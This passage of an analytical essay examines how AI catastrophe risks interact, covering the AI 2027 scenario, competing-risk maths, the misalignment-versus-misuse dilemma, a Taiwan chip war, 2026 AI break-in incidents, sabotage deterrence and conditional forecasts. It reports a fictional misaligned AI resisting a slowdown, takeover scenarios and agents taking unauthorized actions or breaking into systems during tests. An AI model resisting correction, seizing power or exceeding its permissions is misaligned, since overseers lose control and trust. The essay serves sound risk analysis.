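*AI 2027* also assumes some of its conclusions. Its team built numerical models for the timing of AI progress, but had nothing comparable for the chance of misalignment. Lifland says they probably made the AI misaligned because most of them already expected this, though they tried to stay open to changing their minds. He is unsure how likely alignment is to succeed. The scenario therefore shows what the team thinks misalignment could lead to, but gives little evidence that it will occur.

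The format also makes assumptions hard to update. The team began writing in early 2024, when one company seemed to be ahead. By publication, they could see that the race might be closer, but changing this would have affected the whole plot. Lifland now thinks a close race between companies is more likely. He expects it could make companies hurry more, but also make it harder for one of them to gain total power.

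Several similar stories also don't count as independent evidence. AI Futures Project staff helped Veld choose the events of his scenario, and he deliberately kept the original timeline and took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. He tried two other endings that didn't work, and was surprised that his final one came out so similar. He doesn't know whether this reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the situation. Gan's formal model of racing also relies on the AI Futures Project's estimates. If five stories all depend on an assumption with a 30% chance of being true, their agreement doesn't make it any more likely.

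The team has tried to bring in other views. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which other people act out the decisions of governments and companies, although the organizers set the starting conditions. It also got comments from more than 100 people and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Lifland says the second ending was partly meant to stop readers from thinking the authors were more certain than they were. Kokotajlo finds the pace of Veld's scenario too fast and its treaty too optimistic, but takes both seriously because similar things often happen in the exercises.

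AI 2027's authors also defend scenarios as a way to find mistakes. Critics can check and dispute a concrete plan more easily than a vague claim that a clever AI would find some way to win. Kokotajlo now considers it a flaw that Agent-4 gives up so easily in the slowdown ending. He says a realistic Agent-4 would probably find some way to resist.

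## Can one danger make another less likely?

The scenarios in *AI 2027* and its successors mostly describe dangers that make one another worse, but one danger can also make another less likely. If the United States and China had fought an all-out nuclear war in 2028 in *AI 2027*, they would probably have destroyed the power stations and factories that the misaligned AI needed for its takeover in 2030. That would only have replaced one catastrophe with another. A danger offers more useful protection when it lowers the risk from another without causing a catastrophe itself, as when a small AI accident frightens a government into adopting stricter rules.

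### When only the first catastrophe counts

The war and the takeover in this example are competing risks, because whichever came first would prevent the other. To calculate with competing risks, analysts give each route a hazard rate, which is the yearly rate at which it causes a catastrophe as long as none has happened yet. If two routes have constant hazard rates λ₁ and λ₂, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)T). When a catastrophe does happen, the chance that it came by the first route is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). The probability of a catastrophe by the first route is therefore

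P₁ = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) × (1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)T)).

Suppose one route has a hazard rate of 1% a year and another has 2%. Over 50 years, the results are:

| Hazard rate | Risk if this were the only danger | Risk when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 39.3% | 25.9% |
| 2% a year | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| Total | Over 100%, which is impossible | 77.7% |

Neither hazard rate has changed, but each route has less time to cause a catastrophe because the other may do so first. For the same reason, removing the 2% danger would lower the total probability of catastrophe by only 38 percentage points, to 39.3%, even though that danger causes the catastrophe in 51.8% of histories. Some of those histories would instead end in a catastrophe by the other route.

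The effect is small when the risks are small. With annual hazard rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the separate risks over 50 years are 4.9% and 9.5%, and the combined risk is 13.9%, about half a percentage point below their sum.

Timing matters if the rates change. If one danger has a 30% chance of striking in the 2030s and another has a 30% chance in the 2040s, the second can strike only in the 70% of cases where the first didn't, so its overall chance is 21%. But a danger can remain after humanity survives a dangerous decade. *Against racing to AGI* points out that even if the first general AI is safe enough, a more powerful successor might not be.

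### Does alignment make misuse easier?

*Misalignment or misuse?*, by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, describes a possible dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to dominate humanity. If the AGI is misaligned, it may take over, but if it is aligned, the people who control it could use it to take over.

The first half of the dilemma relies on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. One objection is that a moderate amount of power might serve most goals nearly as well, with less effort. Another is that an AGI might act on a collection of learned habits without pursuing any single goal consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that taking over would require little effort from a vastly superior system, and that habits which proved useful in training could include seeking power. They consider the argument credible but not established.

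The second half relies on the fact that would-be dictators need obedient systems, which alignment research could supply. How much it helps them depends on the technique:

| Technique | What it does | Possible effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model toward answers that people rate highly | Makes the model more helpful, including to people with harmful aims |
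| Constitutional AI | Uses feedback from another AI model instead of people | Makes it easier to train a model to behave as its creators want, good or bad |
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest | Can make the model less honest by the same method |
| Robustness training | Keeps behavior stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | Could block attempts to get around safeguards |

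"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method could make harmful systems easier to train. Training a model to be harmless makes misuse harder, but users still find ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it, but outsiders can use representation engineering only if they can get the weights, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

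This evidence is about what the techniques make possible. It doesn't measure how often people have used them for serious harm, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative.

They also argue that the tradeoff isn't inevitable. An AGI aligned with everyone's interests would not help one group oppress the rest, unless someone retrained it. A capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might refuse a tyrant's orders. But many safety researchers want AI systems to accept correction from people, and a system that does will also accept a worse goal from whoever controls it.

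Partial alignment could reduce the dangers of both misalignment and misuse, or leave both in place. A system might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable for a long conspiracy. It might also be obedient enough to help a terrorist once, which could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and still be likely to turn on people later.

A simple formula shows when better alignment is worth the added risk of misuse. Let a be the chance that alignment succeeds, t the risk of a takeover if it fails, and m the risk of catastrophic misuse if it succeeds. If misuse requires aligned AI, the total risk is

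(1 − a)t + am.

Suppose t is 20% and m is 5%. Raising a from 50% to 90% reduces the takeover risk from 10% to 2% but increases the misuse risk from 2.5% to 4.5%, so the total falls from 12.5% to 6.5%. With these assumptions, better alignment lowers the total if t is larger than m and raises it if m is larger. Even when the total falls, it falls by less than the takeover risk does, because the misuse risk rises.

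The same relationship affects how people should combine forecasts. *Against racing to AGI* notes that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI may raise the probability of catastrophic misuse, since it suggests people will be able to control their systems. An analyst who assumes alignment will fail when estimating the risk of takeover, but succeed when estimating the risk of misuse, would overstate the total risk by adding the two estimates.

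### Would a war over Taiwan slow AI down?

A war could delay dangerous AI by cutting off the chips it needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips used in AI processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Only ASML makes the machines that print such chips, so other manufacturers could not quickly replace the lost production. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that a lack of chips, not electricity, was holding back AI data centers.

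A blockade would slow growth before it reduced the number of chips in use. If a company with 100,000 AI chips planned to add another 100,000 in a year, a blockade that stopped 90% of the new ones would leave it with 110,000 instead of 200,000. That would be a severe setback, but the company could still run its existing models and train new ones. A long blockade would have a larger effect because AI chips usually last only a few years. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let developers get more out of the chips they had.

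The extra time would reduce the risk of misalignment only if people used it well. Safety researchers need chips too, and a government at war has strong reasons to give them to the military and to shorten testing. The war could also damage society's ability to correct misaligned systems. Even if the delay lowered the risk from AI, the war might raise the total risk of catastrophe. For example, if a war lowered the risk from AI from 10% to 8% but carried a 3% chance of nuclear catastrophe, the total risk would rise to about 10.8%, assuming the 8% applied only if no nuclear catastrophe occurred.

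A blockade might also make the race closer. China's own emerging supply chain produces some notable AI chips, so American developers could lose part of their lead. Other countries would probably build new factories to avoid depending on Taiwan again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes monitoring AI chips as feasible partly because so few companies make them. New factories in many countries would make a later agreement to limit AI harder to verify.

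Dependence on Taiwanese chips could also make a war less likely, an effect some people call Taiwan's "silicon shield". Vision of Humanity published an estimate that a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion and that China's economy would shrink by about 7% in the first year. But according to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, chips may not deter Beijing, because China cares more about eventual unification than about the economic cost. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to add to the tension over the island, which would weaken any shield.

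War has already damaged AI infrastructure on a much smaller scale. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's cloud networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, which makes such sites attractive targets. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes did not end the Gulf's AI ambitions. Damage to two sites is weak evidence of what would follow the loss of most of the world's advanced chip production, but the case shows that investors and governments may keep building after an attack.

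### Do AI accidents lead to reform?

An accident can lower later risk by exposing a fault while it is still small enough to fix. The AI break-ins of 2026 are a good test of this idea because they were public and alarming but far from catastrophic.

They did bring consequences. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

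The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable.

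So far, these responses have changed security practices more than the pace of development. The lawsuit has not produced a judgment, and the companies have not agreed on a limit. Anthropic released more capable models in November, and by METR's estimate its progress had sped up. Rendall and colleagues cite press reports from September in which President Trump played down calls for a slowdown. In their view, his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

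Only a few months have passed, so stronger rules may still come. It is also hard to tell which measures resulted from the accidents, because concern about rapid progress was growing at the same time. *Misalignment or misuse?* notes that rules based on too little evidence may not work, but governments that wait for better evidence may act too late.

A warning can also lead to a repair that is too narrow. For example, the protections OpenAI added after its agents' June intrusion held for only a day once testing resumed. A long period without accidents, meanwhile, can make people overconfident. Rendall and colleagues compare it to the absence of nuclear war, which has led governments to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

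### Can the threat of sabotage restrain a race?

The threat of an attack might slow a race even if an accident doesn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects sabotage, none should attempt an all-out bid for dominance, and superintelligence arrives later.

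The sabotage could rise through several levels:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil training data or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or power.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on what each level of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centers far from cities and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They advise against burying data centers to protect them, a restraint similar to the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit missile defenses.

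States have sabotaged rivals' weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear project and later American operations against the programs of Iran and North Korea. None of these targets was a nuclear superpower, so the precedents show that sabotage is possible, but not that the United States and China could safely sabotage each other's programs.

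One difficulty is that the threat may cost a racing state too little. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. Suppose V is the value of winning the race, q is the chance that sabotage stops the project, and c is any extra cost that the attack imposes. Compared with stopping, racing is worth (1 − q)V − qc on average. Sabotage deters the state only if

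c > V(1 − q)/q.

The extra loss must exceed a ninth of the value of winning if sabotage works 90% of the time, and the full value if it works half the time. A government that believes the winner will dominate the world might accept almost any loss short of war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In its model of the standoff, a first strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds

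(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first. Greater damage makes a strike less attractive. In the model's AI race, D drops out. Waiting doesn't protect a state from a disaster that its rival may cause anyway, so even a terrible expected disaster gives it no reason to hold back. This conclusion depends on the assumption that one side's restraint has no effect on the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other's pauses, and a high risk of disaster does restrain them.

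A threat of sabotage also works only if states know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually and its military value is hard to judge from outside. Each small advance might seem too minor to justify an attack. A rival could also rebuild its data centers or move its training elsewhere. And the threat might not be believable. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders could decide that sabotage was more dangerous than falling behind.

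In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would spy on and attack one another's projects even without agreed rules, and that rules could make this safer. They propose a recognizable trigger, the point when many AI systems take over AI research entirely. They expect the path from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for a rival to respond. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, has argued that it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state determined to race would have to spend money and time protecting its project.

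These replies make a reasonable case for agreed rules, but they don't show that the threats would prevent more harm than they caused. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence could give safety researchers more time, but finds its overall effect unclear. If companies learned to block cyberattacks, rivals might have only missiles left to use against them. A false report about activity in one data center could then start a war. States might also build AI systems to defeat powerful enemies, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. A race without deterrence could lead to war too, and nobody has shown which danger is greater.

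Other strategists would rather reduce the reward for striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. A government that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack. But resilience alone wouldn't stop the rival from losing control of its system.

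### Remedies that increase another risk

Resilience also conflicts with deterrence, because developers have less reason to fear sabotage if their project can survive it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want developers to protect model weights from criminals and terrorists while leaving their projects vulnerable to sabotage by rival states, but the same locks and software may keep out both groups.

Restricting access to powerful models creates a similar problem. Private weights are harder to misuse, and the developer can repair a misaligned model after release. But restriction gives a few people great power and makes independent safety research harder. Suppose 1,000 outside groups would each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with an openly available model. Their combined risk is about 9.5%. If only three companies have the model, and each has a 1% chance of using it to seize power,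 the risk falls to about 3%. If each has a 4% chance, the risk rises to about 11.5%. Restriction is safer only if the people who keep access are trustworthy enough, or if others can stop them.

A single national project takes this approach further. It would end the race between domestic companies, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to see it as a bid for world domination and perhaps attack it. It would also endanger democracy at home.

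Some remedies avoid these conflicts. *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests that slowing competitive races, requiring independent risk assessments and making companies liable for harm could reduce the risks from both misalignment and misuse. It also recommends that companies check who their customers are, which makes misuse harder without making the AI more obedient.

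## Can the size of the interactions be estimated?

If a remedy lowers one risk but raises another, whether it helps overall depends on how strongly the dangers interact. So far, researchers have produced maps of how harm could unfold, formulas with no numbers filled in, methods for collecting expert estimates and a few forecasts by small groups. None of this work measures how much misalignment, misuse and conflict together add to the risk of catastrophe.

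### Maps and formulas

Chin's pathway models describe the steps that lead to harm, without trying to quantify the risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the pathway runs from an AI model with the relevant skills to the release of an agent, and then to mass injury and death. Such models can show where two pathways share a step and might interact, but not how strong the interaction is.

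Sienicki and Sienicki go further and write an equation for the score of a single route:

ρ = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ).

Each z is a factor, such as an AI system's autonomy or the weakness of safeguards. Each bᵢ is the weight of one factor, and each bᵢⱼ is an extra weight that applies when two factors are present together. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) keeps the score between 0 and 1. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that they have not calibrated the weights and that the scores are not probabilities. They also warn that a positive bᵢⱼ doesn't guarantee a positive interaction in the score.

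An invented example shows why. Two factors are each either absent (0) or present (1). Each has a weight of 2, and their interaction weight is 1. If we treat the scores as probabilities, only the starting level b₀ differs between these two cases:

| b₀ | Neither factor | One factor | Both factors | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 26.9% | +23.5 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 98.2% | −21.1 points |

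The contrast changes sign because σ is steep in the middle of its range and flat near 0 and 1. In the first row, the contrast would still be +8.6 points if the interaction weight were zero. An analyst who chooses this formula has therefore assumed some interaction before looking at any evidence.

### Networks that store expert judgments

A Bayesian network can represent an interaction of any size or sign. If the causes are misalignment and conflict, it stores the four risks needed to calculate the interaction contrast (the risk with neither cause, with each alone, and with both), but someone has to supply those values.

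*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that such networks suit AI risk because they don't require a history of catastrophes. They also give each quantity a range of values instead of a single score, which avoids some false precision. The paper describes these ranges as structured expert assessments, not observed frequencies.

Ranges that reflect experts' real uncertainty may not show whether an interaction is positive or negative. In the earlier example, the risk was 1% with neither factor, 3% with misalignment only, 4% with conflict only and 15% with both, so the contrast was 9 points. Suppose experts instead give ranges of 0.5% to 2%, 1% to 6%, 2% to 8% and 5% to 30%, respectively. The contrast could then be anywhere from −8.5 to +29 points. The extremes are unlikely if the experts' errors are unrelated, but the ranges still allow either sign.

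*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to collect such numbers. Experts estimate how language models at several levels of capability would change each parameter of a risk model. They follow a four-step procedure designed to reduce overconfidence, and the same group estimates every parameter because many of the estimates affect one another. These estimates produce a risk level for a language model of any given capability. But the confidence intervals cover only the experts' uncertainty within the risk model. If the risk model left out the effect of an arms race on security, the intervals could be narrow and still miss much of the risk.

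Analysts can update these estimates as evidence arrives, such as test results for a new AI system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls this the natural framework for AI risk. It also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicized failure. Estimates made soon after the break-ins of 2026 could have this bias.

### What forecasters expect from a race

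Conditional forecasts come closest to putting numbers on interactions. A forecaster estimates the risk of catastrophe, then estimates it again assuming some other event has happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) collected such forecasts from up to eight superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and from 11 experts concerned about AI risk. They forecast whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. On average, the superforecasters put the chance at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

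The table shows each group's estimate of the risk if an event happened, as a multiple of its overall estimate. Only four to six experts answered each question.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race by 2030 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| AI in nuclear weapons control by 2030 | 1.5 | Not asked |
| Declining charity, more corruption or more autocracy by 2050 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| High AI investment with little attention to safety by 2070 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
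| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 23.2 | Not asked |

The ratings suggest that an arms race hardly matters, but the question defined one loosely. It counted either high government spending in both the United States and China, with little research collaboration and rough economic parity, or very high private investment with no dominant company. The forecasters may have already expected much of this, and the definition didn't mention skipped tests or hostility. The nuclear question was also loose, since worry among nuclear risk experts could satisfy it. The 15 events in the main ratings didn't include a war between great powers, for which the best-known number is still Ord's guess that such wars account for about a tenth of existential risk.

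The ratios also understate the difference between a world with the event and a world without it, because the overall estimate includes both. If R is the ratio in the table and q is the probability of the event, the risk with the event is

R(1 − q)/(1 − Rq)

times the risk without it. The experts gave a race a 38% chance, so their ratio of 1.1 becomes about 1.2. The superforecasters gave AI in nuclear control an 18% chance, so their 1.5 becomes about 1.7. These conversions are approximate because they use group averages.

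McCaslin and colleagues also asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events:

- AI systems keep many people from using their money, voting or moving freely.
- Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at fairly low cost.
- AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective.
- Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power.

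The average risk of extinction was 0.94%. It rose to 6.21% if both the pathogen event and the mass deaths happened, which the forecasters gave a 2.82% chance. The risk was 10.7 times the average if all four events happened and 0.3 times the average if none did.

Covering every combination of events is the right design for measuring interactions, but a large rise in risk can occur without any interaction. The risk goes from about 0.3% with none of the events to about 10% with all four. It would rise by the same amount if each event added 2.4 points regardless of the others.

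A forecast may also change because an event is evidence about the danger rather than a cause of it. The superforecasters thought extinction was less likely if nobody had built an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took this as a sign that nobody had built any artificial general intelligence, aligned or not. Similarly, a million deaths caused by AI would show that AI was dangerous, even if the deaths didn't make a later catastrophe more likely.

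These forecasts are fragile. Some participants at first gave answers that implied extinction together with another event was more probable than extinction overall, which is impossible. Between the two surveys, one superforecaster's overall estimate rose from 1% to 4.2%, enough to raise a seven-person average by almost half a percentage point. The largest ratio in the table, 23.2, also depends heavily on one person's answers. McCaslin and colleagues advise against putting much weight on the results.

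A larger group of forecasters could reduce this noise. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction conditional on each of four events from the study. But each question covers only one event, so even thousands of answers wouldn't show how the events interact.

### A model of calm and crisis

A simple model shows what an assessor could miss by ignoring an interaction. Suppose AI failures turn catastrophic at a rate of 0.2% a year in calm periods and 2% a year in crises, and crises fill a tenth of the time. The average rate is

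0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38% a year.

Over 30 years, the risk is 1 − e^(−0.0038 × 30), or 10.8%. An assessor who used the calm rate throughout would get 5.8%, slightly more than half the true figure. All these numbers are invented.

The assessor's mistake comes from the conditions in which the data were collected. Measuring the average rate over a long period with the usual share of crises would give 0.38% without any knowledge of interactions. That average would become wrong only if the frequency of crises changed. Tests that companies run in peacetime are closer to the assessor's data, since they contain no crises.

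If c is the calm rate, s is the share of time in crisis and r is the ratio of the crisis rate to the calm rate, the average rate is

c × (1 + s(r − 1)).

The share and the ratio have almost the same influence, because the formula multiplies s by r − 1. Doubling the share from 10% to 20% raises the 30-year risk from 10.8% to 15.5%. Doubling the ratio from 10 to 20 raises it to 16.0%. The table keeps the calm rate at 0.2%:

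| Share of time in crisis | Crisis rate 2 times the calm rate | 10 times | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 11.0% | 30.0% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| 20% | 6.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 71.3% |

In practice, the ratio probably matters more, because people know so little about it. Historians can estimate how much time states have spent in crisis, but there is no comparable record of AI failures in crises. The share is uncertain mainly because it depends on what counts as a crisis. In Barrett and colleagues' nuclear model, the United States and Russia spend less than 0.2% of the time in crisis. With that share and a ratio of 10, the 30-year risk would be only 5.9%. If a "crisis" includes any period when developers are racing a close rival, the share could cover most of the next 30 years, but the ratio would probably be lower, since most such periods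 are far less tense than a nuclear standoff.

Uncertainty about the ratio also raises the estimate. If crises fill a tenth of the time and an analyst considers ratios of 2 and 100 equally likely, the risk is the average of 6.4% and 48.0%, or about 27%. If the analyst instead used a single middle value of 14, roughly the geometric mean of the two ratios, the model would give only 13%.

### Why good numbers are hard to get

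No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases from which to estimate the interactions. Even a long record without one would be weak evidence about the risk during crises. To rule out a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe during crises with 95% confidence, the world would have to go through about 148 years of crisis without a catastrophe. If the world were in crisis a tenth of the time, that would take nearly 1,500 years.

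Smaller incidents are more common, but few are known to involve both factors. The best-documented cases of agents exceeding their orders happened in company tests, and AI's role in the Minab school strike is still unclear.

Expert estimates can't easily fill the gap. Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, and that careful elicitation is expensive. Some participants in their workshop wanted to test language models as substitutes for human experts, while others worried that the approach was new and unvalidated. One study cited by Jackson and colleagues found that language models can supply informative starting estimates for Bayesian models but are unreliable in some ways.

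Experts also disagree too much about the basic risk to estimate how much the interactions add to it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in 2023. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Even if both groups agreed that conflict doubles the risk, their estimates of how much it adds would differ by a factor of about 170. The researchers did not ask for forecasts conditional on several events at once, so their study can't show how the events would interact.

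Experts may also have included interactions in their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% for an AI-related catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in themselves. Adding a separate estimate for nuclear war to the first group's figures could therefore count some wars twice, the same problem as with Ord's estimates.

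The chance of at least one serious harm from AI depends heavily on how much the risks overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who saw at least a 10% chance of very serious harm within five years in 18 of 24 risk categories without additional efforts to reduce the risks. The threshold for very serious harm was, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below a catastrophe as defined here. Suppose each of the 18 chances is exactly 10%. The chance of at least one harm is then 85% if the harms are independent, 10% if they always happen together, and 100% if they overlap as little as possible.

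### What could researchers measure instead?

Smaller events with the same causes could stand in for catastrophes. For each of these measures, researchers would compare tense or hurried periods with ordinary ones:

- The share of agent runs that include an unauthorized action, in the weeks before a product release and in other weeks.
- The number of known faults that a developer leaves unrepaired at release, when a rival is close behind and when none is.
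- The time it takes to notice and stop a stray agent, during an emergency and in normal conditions.
- The share of officials in an exercise who call an ambiguous intrusion an attack, after a random draw has given them a calm or a tense background story.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that researchers could also track how the time between important new capabilities reaching users compares with the time it takes to assess them and respond. If rivalry cut the time between new capabilities from six months to three while assessment and response still took four, developers would begin to fall behind. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this mismatch doesn't prove that safeguards are inadequate, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior.

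Experiments could measure some interactions directly. Suppose researchers run an agent 1,000 times in each of four conditions, with or without a tight deadline and with or without broad access. The agent takes unauthorized actions in 1% of runs with neither, 3% with only the deadline, 4% with only broad access and 15% with both. The increase with both is 9 percentage points larger than the sum of the two separate increases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 12. That would be good evidence of an interaction in this setting.

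The method works only for fairly common behavior. In AISI's tests, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, so 1,000 runs would probably be enough to study them. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, and at that rate 1,000 runs would usually include none.

Records from real deployments are harder to interpret than experiments. Companies may run more tests before a release, so researchers should compare rates instead of totals. Security teams may search harder in a tense period and find incidents they would otherwise have missed, but military secrecy hides the cases that matter most for conflict.

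Even a good measurement of an interaction covers only part of the path to catastrophe. If deadlines triple the rate of unauthorized actions, the risk of catastrophe triples only if each action remains as likely to lead to one. The risk would rise more if hurried staff were also slower to stop the agent, and less if most of the additional actions were trivial.

### Are rough models worth making?

The case for rough models is that people who make decisions about AI already rely on estimates, often without stating them. Anyone who writes down a model has to say which events count, which factors depend on each other and what each estimate leaves out. Others can then change one assumption and see how the result changes. Doing this with the calm-and-crisis model shows that a peacetime test record may be the wrong evidence for a crisis, whatever the exact rates are.

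The case against them is that readers may remember the result and forget the assumptions. A figure such as 10.8% looks like a measurement, although every input was invented. Adding interactions can make this worse, because a more detailed model looks more realistic even without evidence for the additional numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki wrote out their equations in detail but decline to give any probability of extinction.

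Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. A rough model is a poor basis for stating the total risk or for claiming that one policy is slightly safer than another. It is more useful for finding conclusions that hold across a wide range of inputs. For example, the assessor who used only the calm rate underestimated the risk in every cell of the calm-and-crisis table, although the true figure ranged from 6.1%, barely above the assessor's 5.8%, to 71.3%.
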